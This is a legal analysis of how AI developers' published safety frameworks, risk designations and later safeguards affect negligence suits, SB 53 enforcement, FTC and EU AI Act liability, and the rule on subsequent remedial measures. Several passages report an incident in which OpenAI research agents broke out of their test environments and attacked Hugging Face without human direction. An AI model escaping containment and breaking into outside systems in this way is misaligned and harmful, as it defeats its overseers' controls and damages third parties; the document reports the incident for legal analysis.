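The best counterargument is that a company's rule reflects knowledge outsiders lack about its product and what each precaution costs, and that the company usually writes the rule before any lawsuit could influence it. The reasoning in *Wright* also fits a store manual better than a framework. Wal-Mart wrote its manuals for its staff, while developers publish frameworks partly to reassure customers and governments, and present the safeguards as what makes a release acceptable.

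California's courts admit an employer's safety rules as evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a fatal collision with a police car on an emergency call, the state's Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the police department's driving rules, along with an instruction that the rules did not fix the standard of care. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Pollock v. Florida Department of Highway Patrol* (2004) that a written policy can help a jury decide whether someone was negligent but cannot create a new duty to the public. Virginia's courts have generally excluded private rules from negligence cases since *Virginia Railway & Power Company v. Godsey* (1915).

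In California or Florida, A's victims could show the jury A's promise of identity checks. The promise would help them most in arguing that the checks were not too costly, because A had already decided that they were feasible and worth having. A could reply that its filters provided most of the protection, and that people willing to build a weapon would also have been willing to steal an identity, so the missing checks made no difference.

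### Promises that other people rely on

The victims could also argue that A took on a duty by promising to protect them. Under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who undertakes a service for someone else that they should recognise as necessary to protect third parties must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable only if their failure to do so increased the risk of physical harm, if they had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victims, or if the harm happened because somebody relied on the undertaking.

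*Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) is the classic example of reliance. The light at a Coast Guard lighthouse failed, and a tug ran aground, damaging the cargo on its barge. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but once it did so and sailors relied on the light, it had to keep the light in good order.

The people injured on 1 September had probably never heard of A's framework, so their better argument is that someone else relied on it. If a company sold a research assistant built on A's model and skipped its own identity checks because A had promised to carry them out, the company's reliance may be enough to support the injured people's claim.

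Increased risk is harder to show because courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had promised nothing. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a motorcyclist collided with a car at a junction with poor visibility. Property developers had agreed to install traffic lights there as a condition of a building project, but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court held that they owed the motorcyclist no duty, since the delay left the junction no more dangerous than before. A's unfinished identity checks likewise seem not to have increased the risk. The victims would answer that A created the danger by releasing the model, but that is an ordinary negligence claim and does not depend on the promise. The undertaking argument is therefore most useful where a court has decided that AI developers owe strangers no general duty to prevent misuse.

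Courts also read an undertaking narrowly. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who said silicone breast implants had harmed them sued Dow Chemical, which had studied silicones for the implants' manufacturer, a company it partly owned. The California Supreme Court held that this research was not an undertaking to make the implants safe. An outside evaluator such as METR could make the same argument, particularly if it has stated that it was not checking compliance with a developer's thresholds.

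### What SB 53 requires and forbids

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places a statutory duty on large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. These are companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that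 escapes its developer's control.

A developer chooses the content of its framework and may change it, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card can meet this requirement, so designations that developers used to publish voluntarily now often appear in documents the state requires. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could request it.

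The Act also bars frontier developers of any size from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large ones from making such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances."

The exemption requires a developer to have acted both in good faith and reasonably. An executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe, but whose staff never finished the tests, has acted in good faith but may have been unreasonable. A statement that the company "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold is hard to call false if the company did have doubts. A statement that the model falls below the threshold is riskier, because later tests may contradict it and the company will then have to show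 that its earlier testing justified the claim.

The good-faith exemption covers only statements. A large developer that fails to comply with its framework has violated the Act even if it honestly thought it was complying, although the court may treat the violation as less severe.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only a large frontier developer can incur it, so a smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act. The penalty section also doesn't provide for a court order requiring a developer to follow its framework, so a state that wants one needs another statute.

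### Private suits that borrow the statute

Injured people cannot collect the penalty, but they may be able to use the violation to prove negligence in their own lawsuits, without waiting for the Attorney General to act. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach of the duty of care. In California, section 669 of the Evidence Code creates a presumption of negligence if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

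The text of SB 53 gives them some support. Its duties are "cumulative with any other duties" under other law, and it does not limit existing rights or remedies. Section 669 is existing law. The restriction on who may sue applies to the civil penalty, and the legislature could have barred everyone else from relying on a violation for any purpose but did not.

A's lawyers would start with the Act's purpose. The legislature declared that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. A would argue that the Act therefore leaves due care to ordinary negligence law. The victims would reply that a duty to comply with a framework does more than inform people, and that the duty is about preventing mass casualties. A's argument would be stronger if the attack had injured only a dozen people, because the Act concerns risks of more than 50 deaths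 or serious injuries. But a risk of that size can also lead to a smaller attack.

A's best objection is that it wrote the rule itself. Judges borrow a statute's standard because a legislature has considered what everyone should do, but here the legislature left the details to each company. If courts applied negligence per se, A would be presumed negligent for missing the identity checks, while a competitor whose framework never mentioned them would not. The Indiana court wanted to avoid that result in *Wright*. Judges seem more likely to admit an SB 53 violation as evidence of negligence than to let it decide the question, except perhaps where a developer ignored its framework altogether.

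California's Unfair Competition Law offers another route. It covers "unlawful" business practices, and courts let plaintiffs borrow other statutes to show this. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers proceed with a claim based on a federal bank disclosure law, although Congress had repealed the section that let private people sue under it. A customer of A who paid extra because A promised identity checks might therefore sue over the broken framework. However, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property and can obtain only restitution or an injunction, so the law does little for people a weapon has injured.

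New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The Attorney General enforces it, as in California, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act states that it creates no private right of action. New York courts ordinarily treat the violation of a state safety statute as negligence per se, but a developer would argue that doing so here would let private plaintiffs enforce the Act indirectly. The victims would reply that they are suing for negligence, as they could have before the Act.

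Illinois's SB 315 also combines a published framework with enforcement by the state Attorney General, and adds outside audits. An auditor's finding that a developer had departed from its framework would be easier for a jury to follow than a dispute between the parties' experts. But Illinois courts give a violation less effect. In *Kalata v. Anheuser-Busch* (1991), a case about a fall on stairs that did not comply with the building code, the state Supreme Court held that violating a safety law is evidence of negligence, which the defendant can answer by showing it acted reasonably.

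### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

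OpenAI had designated the model High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. These are separate from filters against criminal customers. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the required safeguards in place before release.

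OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. In the model's system card, OpenAI said the extra safeguards are needed only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

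No court has decided how to read an AI developer's framework. The state could borrow the contract law rule that ambiguous wording counts against its drafter, which seems fair when only the drafter can rewrite the document. OpenAI could argue that a company should not pay a penalty for breaking a rule with two reasonable readings. The system card does not settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. If "in conjunction with" only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI complied. If it added a new condition, OpenAI had changed its framework and had to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

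OpenAI's factual position also has a weakness, because it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, whose results its internal experts confirmed. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI therefore resolved its doubts about autonomy in favour of release, although it had resolved its doubts about hacking in favour of caution. It may have had good reasons for the difference, since the autonomy tests may have been clearer, but an investigator would want to see those reasons.

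OpenAI's designation made the dispute possible. If OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High, its framework would not have required the safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had little basis for a complaint. The hedged wording does not help OpenAI here as it would in a tort case, because the state would not have to prove what the model could do, only that OpenAI treated it as High, that the framework therefore required safeguards, and that they were missing. A precautionary designation proves the first point as well as an unqualified finding would.

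The missing safeguards help an injured person's claim only if they would have prevented the injury. Protections against a deceptive model would probably not have stopped a criminal who asked GPT-5.3-Codex for help and received it. They would matter much more in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where no human told the agents to break in.

The Midas Project made further allegations in September. By then OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) described it as the policy SB 53 requires. The framework committed OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and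 GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations in the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had designated Astra as Critical under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its safety work. It said the newer document explains how that work fits particular regulations. This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity, where a judge might accept a Critical designation as a tier under another name. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk.

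SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counts separately.

California is not known to have sought a penalty over either set of allegations. In February, the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law while investigating the Hugging Face attack. When the state sued in November, the title page of its complaint cited the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute but not SB 53.

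The Unfair Competition Law has practical advantages for the state. Judges can issue injunctions under it, and the state does not have to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its penalties are smaller, but they can add up. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The total was that high because the trial judge had counted a very large number of misleading communications separately.

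### Promises as deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has enforced companies' published promises in this way for years, mostly in privacy cases. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), hackers broke into a hotel group's computers three times and took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers, although the company's privacy policy promised reasonable protection. A federal appeals court let the FTC proceed with an unfairness claim as well as its deception claim. The court reasoned that a company acts unfairly if it attracts customers with a privacy policy and then spends too little to honour it.

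As with a privacy policy, few customers read a framework but many rely on the impression it gives. A's promise to add identity checks whenever it designates a model High describes its current practice as well as its intentions, so the promise becomes misleading on the date A designates a model High without adding the checks. A vaguer promise, such as a commitment to put safety first, is much harder to prove false. A would also argue that it wrote its framework for governments and researchers, and that no ordinary consumer chose its chatbot because of a biology threshold.

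The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its main way of obtaining refunds for consumers. The FTC typically negotiates an order that binds the company for 20 years, and fines the company if it breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. Such an order could turn parts of a developer's framework into federal obligations that the developer cannot revise by publishing a new version.

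In September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The FTC has not published its legal theory and is not known to have brought a case since, so it is unclear whether frameworks are part of the inquiry. Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the investigations were growing just as companies began adopting a self-regulatory safety framework set out by President Trump. Nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring a voluntary framework, but if a company tells customers it follows one and does not, the FTC can bring an ordinary deception case.

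Private people cannot sue under section 5, but every state has its own version, and many allow private suits. Florida's courts give great weight to the FTC's interpretations when they apply the state's trade practices statute. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. This claim concerns what the company left out, so a published designation could help OpenAI as well as hurt it. A company that declared a danger in its system card has not hidden that danger, although it may have hidden others.

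California alleges that OpenAI's assurances were false. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI told the public that it used robust monitoring and tested its models in environments secure enough to contain them, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had itself called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to put its agents under stronger controls. The allegation of broken policies matters more here than it would in a negligence case, because the state does not need to show that OpenAI's rules were the right ones, only that OpenAI gave the impression that it was following them.

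OpenAI might answer that its safety statements are contributions to a public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument when it was sued over press releases and letters defending itself against accusations that its suppliers mistreated workers. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the statements were commercial speech, because a business was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling, and Nike settled. A system card is closer to advertising than Nike's letters were, because it accompanies a product and describes it.

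### The European Union

The EU's AI Act directly regulates the most capable general-purpose models. A model counts as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes such capabilities when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The developer may argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and can also classify a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative.

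By notifying the Commission, a developer concedes that its model meets a legal condition based mostly on computing power. The notification is little evidence of whether the model can help someone make a weapon, so it differs from a capability designation. But a developer that tells the Commission its model poses no systemic risk, after telling the public that it cannot rule out High capability in biology, will have trouble reconciling the two statements.

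Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes these duties in more detail. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own means of complying are adequate.

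The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework with measurable risk tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what would be too dangerous. The Code names the same four risk categories as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error.

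The signatory explains this decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report describes the model's capabilities, the tests and the safeguards, and justifies the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is normally more detailed than a public system card, and the Commission must protect confidential information in it. OpenAI may have given the AI Office the risk tiers that the Midas Project could not find in its system cards. If so, that would help OpenAI with the AI Office but would not satisfy a Californian law that requires published summaries.

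Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for any single violation. The power took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission has to show that the developer broke the Act intentionally or negligently, and a designation would be most useful as evidence of that. Suppose Developer A reported to the AI Office in March that its model had reached the tier for helping novices make weapons, and that identity checks made the remaining risk acceptable, but by September the checks still did not exist. The Commission could use the report to prove that A knew of the risk, and that by A's own reasoning the model should not have been on the market.

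Because breaking the Code is not itself an infringement, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, for example of the duty to reduce systemic risks. A could argue that its filters were enough without the checks. The Commission must still take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so the fine could be higher if a company broke its commitments or lower if it honoured them in good faith.

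The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It could ask for A's internal test results and compare them with the Model Report and the system card. If A's staff had written that the model was clearly dangerous and A reported only that it could not rule this out, A might be fined for that answer as well as for the missing safeguard. However, in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to hand over documents but may not force it to give answers that amount to admitting an infringement.

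Someone injured in Europe would receive none of the fine. But under the new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a product was defective if the victim shows it broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. A's victims would argue that the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is such a requirement. A would reply that the duty governs how a developer manages risk and sets no standard for the product itself. The presumption would help the victims more than an SB 53 violation would help their counterparts in California, since a European victim need not prove negligence.

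## Precautionary safeguards and the rule on later repairs

Suppose that on 1 October Developer A switched on the identity checks it had promised in its framework. The victims of its model want to tell the jury that A finished the job within a month of the attack, after neglecting it for the previous six months. Most American courts would exclude this evidence because the checks are a subsequent remedial measure, meaning a precaution that would have made a harm less likely but was taken only after the harm occurred. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using such a measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

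The victims can still prove that A had no identity checks on 1 September and had promised to have them, because both facts predate the attack. The rule only stops them from presenting the October change as an admission of fault.

### Why courts keep repairs from the jury

The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it in its notes on *Rule 407* (2010). The first is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since people also repair things after accidents that were nobody's fault. The committee quoted Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. But a jury could still reasonably infer fault from some repairs, so the committee relied mainly on the second reason, that people might leave a danger in place if they expected a repair to count against them. The committee meant the rule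 to cover safety devices, new company rules and the dismissal of employees as well as repairs, so it would probably also cover a stricter filter or a rewritten framework.

According to *The Exploding Pinto*, a Harvard Wiki teaching page on evidence law, there are no data on whether the fear that a repair will be used as evidence stops people from making it, and most individuals may never have heard of the rule. Large AI developers have lawyers who know the rule well, so they are among the defendants it is most likely to influence.

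### What the exceptions allow

The rule bars only certain uses of the evidence. The victims may still mention the October checks to impeach a witness (attack their credibility). They may also use the checks to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution, but only if A disputes the point.

In *Powers v. J. B. Michael* (1964), a road contractor put out warning signs after an accident, and a federal appeals court allowed the signs as evidence that the contractor controlled that part of the road. A similar dispute could arise if A blamed the missing identity checks on the company that built the research assistant. The October change would help show that A itself could control who used the model.

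Whether feasibility is in dispute depends on what A's witnesses say. If an engineer testifies that identity checks could not have worked in March, the victims may show that they worked in October. A can prevent this by admitting before trial that the checks were feasible. Testimony that a precaution was possible but unwise is harder to classify. In *Anderson v. Malloy* (1983), a woman attacked in a motel room sued the owners, who installed peepholes and safety chains after the attack but said that these would have given guests a false sense of security. As Harvard Wiki's *The Aluminum Gear Box* explains, the court thought that feasibility included whether a device would be useful, so the owners had disputed feasibility and the guest could rebut them with evidence of the later installation.

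Maryland's highest court took a narrower view in *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997). A hospital stopped a heart patient's blood thinner before surgery, postponed the operation, and changed its procedure after he died. His surgeon testified that restarting the drug would have been unsafe. The court kept evidence of the change from the jury because the surgeon had defended a medical judgement without denying that another course was possible. Developer A could try to defend its March decision by similarly arguing that identity checks would have shut out too many honest researchers. That testimony would be awkward because its own framework had promised the checks.

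Courts also limit the use of later repairs for impeachment, since a repair could be offered to contradict almost any denial of negligence. If an executive testified that A's March safeguards were the strongest anyone could have built, a court would probably admit the later repair to impeach that testimony, but not if the executive had only called the safeguards reasonable.

### The dates in A's trial

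A added its first safeguards on 1 March, six months before anyone was hurt, so the rule does not exclude evidence of them. The drafters settled this in 1997 by amending the rule to cover only measures taken after the injury. According to Graham's *Subsequent remedial measures*, Florida's courts read their own rule the same way.

The March safeguards will not hurt A much, and A will usually want the jury to hear about them. Changes between March and September are riskier for A. Suppose A built better filters in July but applied them only to new customers, and the attackers used an older account. The July upgrade came before the harm, so the victims can use it to argue that A already knew the March filters were too weak.

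A tightened its safeguards on 1 October, after the harm, so the rule covers the change. A might not have known about the attack, since a developer can take months to learn that a criminal used its model. The Arizona Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. State* (2010) that the rule does not require the defendant to have known about the harm. *Rationale*, a chapter of an evidence treatise, quotes the court's reasoning that defendants may also fear claims by people they have not yet heard of. Other courts may disagree.

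A's defence on causation also makes the rule harder to invoke. The rule covers only measures that would have made the harm less likely, but A will be telling the jury that identity checks would have made no difference to people willing to steal an identity. A can reconcile the two positions by saying that the checks would have reduced the risk in general without stopping these particular attackers, but the judge may question this.

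### A's safeguards in B's trial

When the victims of B's model sue only B, A is not a party, and most federal appeals courts hold that Rule 407 does not cover a non-party's actions. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, applied this rule in *Pau v. Yosemite Park and Curry Co* (1991). In 1985, a family in Yosemite rented bicycles for a trail that the rental company's brochure called safe, and the mother, Eleanor So, lost control going downhill and died. Afterwards, the National Park Service put up a sign banning rental bicycles from the trail, and the company issued a new brochure telling renters not to use it. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had excluded the Park Service's sign. The second jury, like the first, found for the company. On a second appeal, in *Pau v. Yosemite Park and Curry Company* (1994), the Ninth Circuit kept the new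 brochure out because it was the defendant's own repair.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and nearby states, gave the fullest reasoning in *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004). A road-building machine reversed over Timothy Diehl, a labourer, and crushed his leg. His employer then welded a guard over the rear wheels, moved the reversing alarm to the back and added warning signs. Diehl sued the machine's manufacturer, and the trial judge excluded evidence of the employer's changes. The Third Circuit ordered a new trial. It reasoned that admitting evidence of a repair does not discourage the repair when whoever made it is not being sued, because the evidence cannot expose them to liability. It added that nobody can admit fault on another company's behalf. The court also thought the evidence could have persuaded the jury, since the employer knew the machine and had changed it to prevent the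 same accident.

This reasoning applies to Developer A even when its own victims are suing it in another court. Rule 407 still keeps the October change out of A's trial, even if the jury in B's trial hears about it. If the victims sue A and B together, however, A is a party to that trial and would want a separate one, so that the jury deciding its case does not hear about the October change.

The trial judge in *Diehl* had a reasonable argument for the opposite view, because the rule's text makes no exception for non-parties. A later defendant argued to the Third Circuit that *Diehl* was wrong, but the judges said they could not overrule it.

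B's better argument is that A's later conduct is irrelevant or misleading, which lets a judge exclude it under Rule 403. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), the plaintiff brought another company's 1984 snow thrower into court to compare with AMF's machine from the early 1970s. The appeals court held that the judge should not have allowed this, because a design that another company developed years later did not show whether AMF's machine was reasonably safe when it was made. In *Diehl*, by contrast, nobody disputed that the manufacturer could have welded on a guard in 1970.

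By that test, the October version of A's safeguards is weaker evidence against B than the March version. B could have made the October changes in June if A only finished its identity checks, but not if A retrained its filters on the attackers' own requests, which nobody had until September.

### California, Florida and defective products

State courts apply their own versions of the rule. California's, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, bars evidence of later measures when it is offered to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", and does not mention defective products. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a passenger injured when a vehicle plunged into a canyon blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer switched to iron three years after the accident. The Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict for the passenger and held that the jury could hear about the switch, because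 strict liability for a defective product requires neither negligence nor culpable conduct.

The court also doubted that the rule served any purpose against a mass producer. It reasoned that a company selling tens of thousands of vehicles would not leave a bad gearbox in place and face many more lawsuits just to exclude evidence from one trial. Justice Clark dissented, pointing out that manufacturers change their products for many reasons, such as cost or appearance, and that a jury told of a single change might treat it as decisive.

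Each argument has some force for AI. A developer that left a known weakness in its filters would risk another attack through it, so the *Ault* court's reasoning probably holds, and evidence rules would not deter the developer from fixing it. But developers change their filters far more often than carmakers change gearboxes, and most of those changes are unrelated to any particular injury.

A victim who sues A in a California state court therefore has a reason to add a strict liability claim. If the court accepts that a model is a product, the jury can hear about the October checks on that claim, with an instruction to ignore them when deciding negligence. A Florida jury could not, because the Florida Statutes' *Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) expressly extends the exclusion to product defects. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Rule 407*, by contrast, lists proof of a dangerous defect among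 the permitted uses.

Federal courts generally apply the federal rule even to state-law claims, so A would prefer to be in federal court. But A may not be able to move the case there, because a company sued in its home state's courts generally cannot remove the case just because the plaintiff is from another state. This limit would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic in California courts, since both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

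### Near misses and later models

The rule on later repairs doesn't protect a precaution taken after a near miss if an injury comes later, because a near miss injures nobody. If A's staff had stopped a weapons request in May and tightened the filters that week, the September victims could tell the jury about it. The same applies when the precaution followed an injury to someone else. Harvard Wiki's *Locking the Barn Door* gives students the example of a building firm whose crane hits a pedestrian. The firm orders its crews to post a lookout, and the next day the crane hits another pedestrian in the same place. The first pedestrian cannot use the order to prove negligence, but the second can, because the order came before his injury.

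According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. If OpenAI had isolated its test systems better in June and the agents had still broken out, a plaintiff could have used the June change as evidence that OpenAI knew of the problem. The rule gives more protection to the changes OpenAI made in August, after the attack. It therefore helps a company more if the company waits until harm has occurred before making changes, although acting in June would have given OpenAI a much better answer to the charge of carelessness.

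OpenAI also tightened its safeguards on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, slowing work on it in August as its framework required. OpenAI told Axios that Astra had played no part in the attack (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A plaintiff injured by one model would have difficulty using safeguards on another as evidence. If the safeguards show what the first model needed, they would have made the injury less likely, so the rule on later repairs applies. Safeguards that would have made no difference to the first model are probably irrelevant.

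Rule 407 would probably cover some of OpenAI's August measures but not others. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes them as a response to the attack and, separately, to early evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all cyber-related work, including work that did not involve Astra. Those requirements cover the kind of test that went wrong in July, so the rule would probably treat them as remedial whatever OpenAI's reasons, because its wording concerns what a measure would have prevented. Filters that stop paying customers from using Astra for hacking are different, because no customer caused the July attack.

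### Pauses and cancelled releases

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments and expand monitoring. A pause can be a remedial measure, since stopping a dangerous activity reduces the risk of harm at least as much as adding a safeguard does, but it has to be a pause in the activity that caused the harm. The July attack happened during cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model for internal use only. The two-week pause covered training of models that OpenAI meant to release. A plaintiff could argue that this pause would not have prevented the attack and that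 the rule therefore does not cover it, though the judge might then ask what the pause proves.

Withdrawing a model that harmed people is a remedial measure, but cancelling the release of the developer's next model usually is not. Keeping an unreleased model off the market in October, for example, could not have prevented a September attack that used a different model.

Protection also depends on the developer having acted voluntarily, because the rule exists to encourage people to make repairs. Graham notes that a government-ordered recall gets no protection. If a court grants Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development of new models, OpenAI could not use the rule to keep the resulting pause out of a later case. It is less clear whether a pause is voluntary when the developer's own framework requires it, as OpenAI's did when it slowed Astra. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with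 their frameworks, so a plaintiff could argue that such a pause was compulsory. The developer could reply that it wrote the requirement and could have written a weaker one, so denying protection would discourage the kind of promise the legislature wanted. No court is known to have decided the point.

In California's own lawsuit, OpenAI may want to present evidence of its repairs to argue that the injunction the state seeks is unnecessary. The Los Angeles Times reports that the company says it is adding stronger controls on agents and more isolated test environments. Section 1151 does not stop a defendant from offering its own improvements to show that the danger has passed. Once OpenAI does so, however, the state can ask how quickly it made the improvements and whether it could have made them before July. The state might also argue from *Ault* that section 1151 does not apply to its unfair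 competition claim, since a business can violate unfair competition law without being negligent. OpenAI would answer that the state has accused it of a great deal of fault.

### Reports on what went wrong

A developer that investigates an incident and publishes the findings gets much less protection than one that quietly fixes the problem. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), the families of passengers killed in a 1974 crash used two reports on Pan Am's safety record. Pan Am had written one itself and finished it too soon after the crash for it to have been a response. The court admitted it as a statement by Pan Am's employees about their work. The Federal Aviation Administration had started the other report five days after the crash. Pan Am called that report a remedial measure, but the court disagreed because the airline had a legal duty to cooperate and so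 had not taken part voluntarily.

The court left open whether a voluntary report after an accident counts as a measure. It cited two courts that had protected only the repair, not the first steps towards finding out whether one was necessary. A federal judge in Georgia had disagreed in *Alimenta v. Stauffer* (1984), a fraud case about an accounting report. Graham writes that in Florida the rule does not cover tests and reports after an accident. The majority's view follows the wording more closely, because a report by itself would not have prevented anything.

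On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it disclosed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. That is a party statement about what OpenAI overlooked before the harm, and under the majority view the rule on later repairs does not exclude it. The technical report also describes OpenAI's steps to prevent another attack, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). A judge could let the jury read the findings but redact the remedies, so the jury might not hear what OpenAI did about the signs it had missed.

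OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they published 91 pages on the events of 7 to 13 July. Unlike the aviation authority's investigation, this work was commissioned voluntarily by OpenAI, which would have a fair claim to protection for it if a court treated investigations as remedial measures. Otherwise, OpenAI would object that the analysis was hearsay. The plaintiff would answer that OpenAI had authorised the two groups to speak on the subject or had adopted their findings, or would call the investigators as witnesses.

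A developer's warnings to customers can also be used against it. Texas Rule of Evidence 407 makes a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer of a defect in one of its products admissible against the manufacturer to prove the defect. If A wrote to the research assistant company in October that A's biology filters had a flaw, a Texas court that treated the model as a product could let the victims use the letter as evidence of the flaw.

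A new designation also resembles a report more than a repair. If A announced on 1 October that it now judged its model to be High, without the earlier doubt, the rule would protect the extra safeguards but probably not the judgement.

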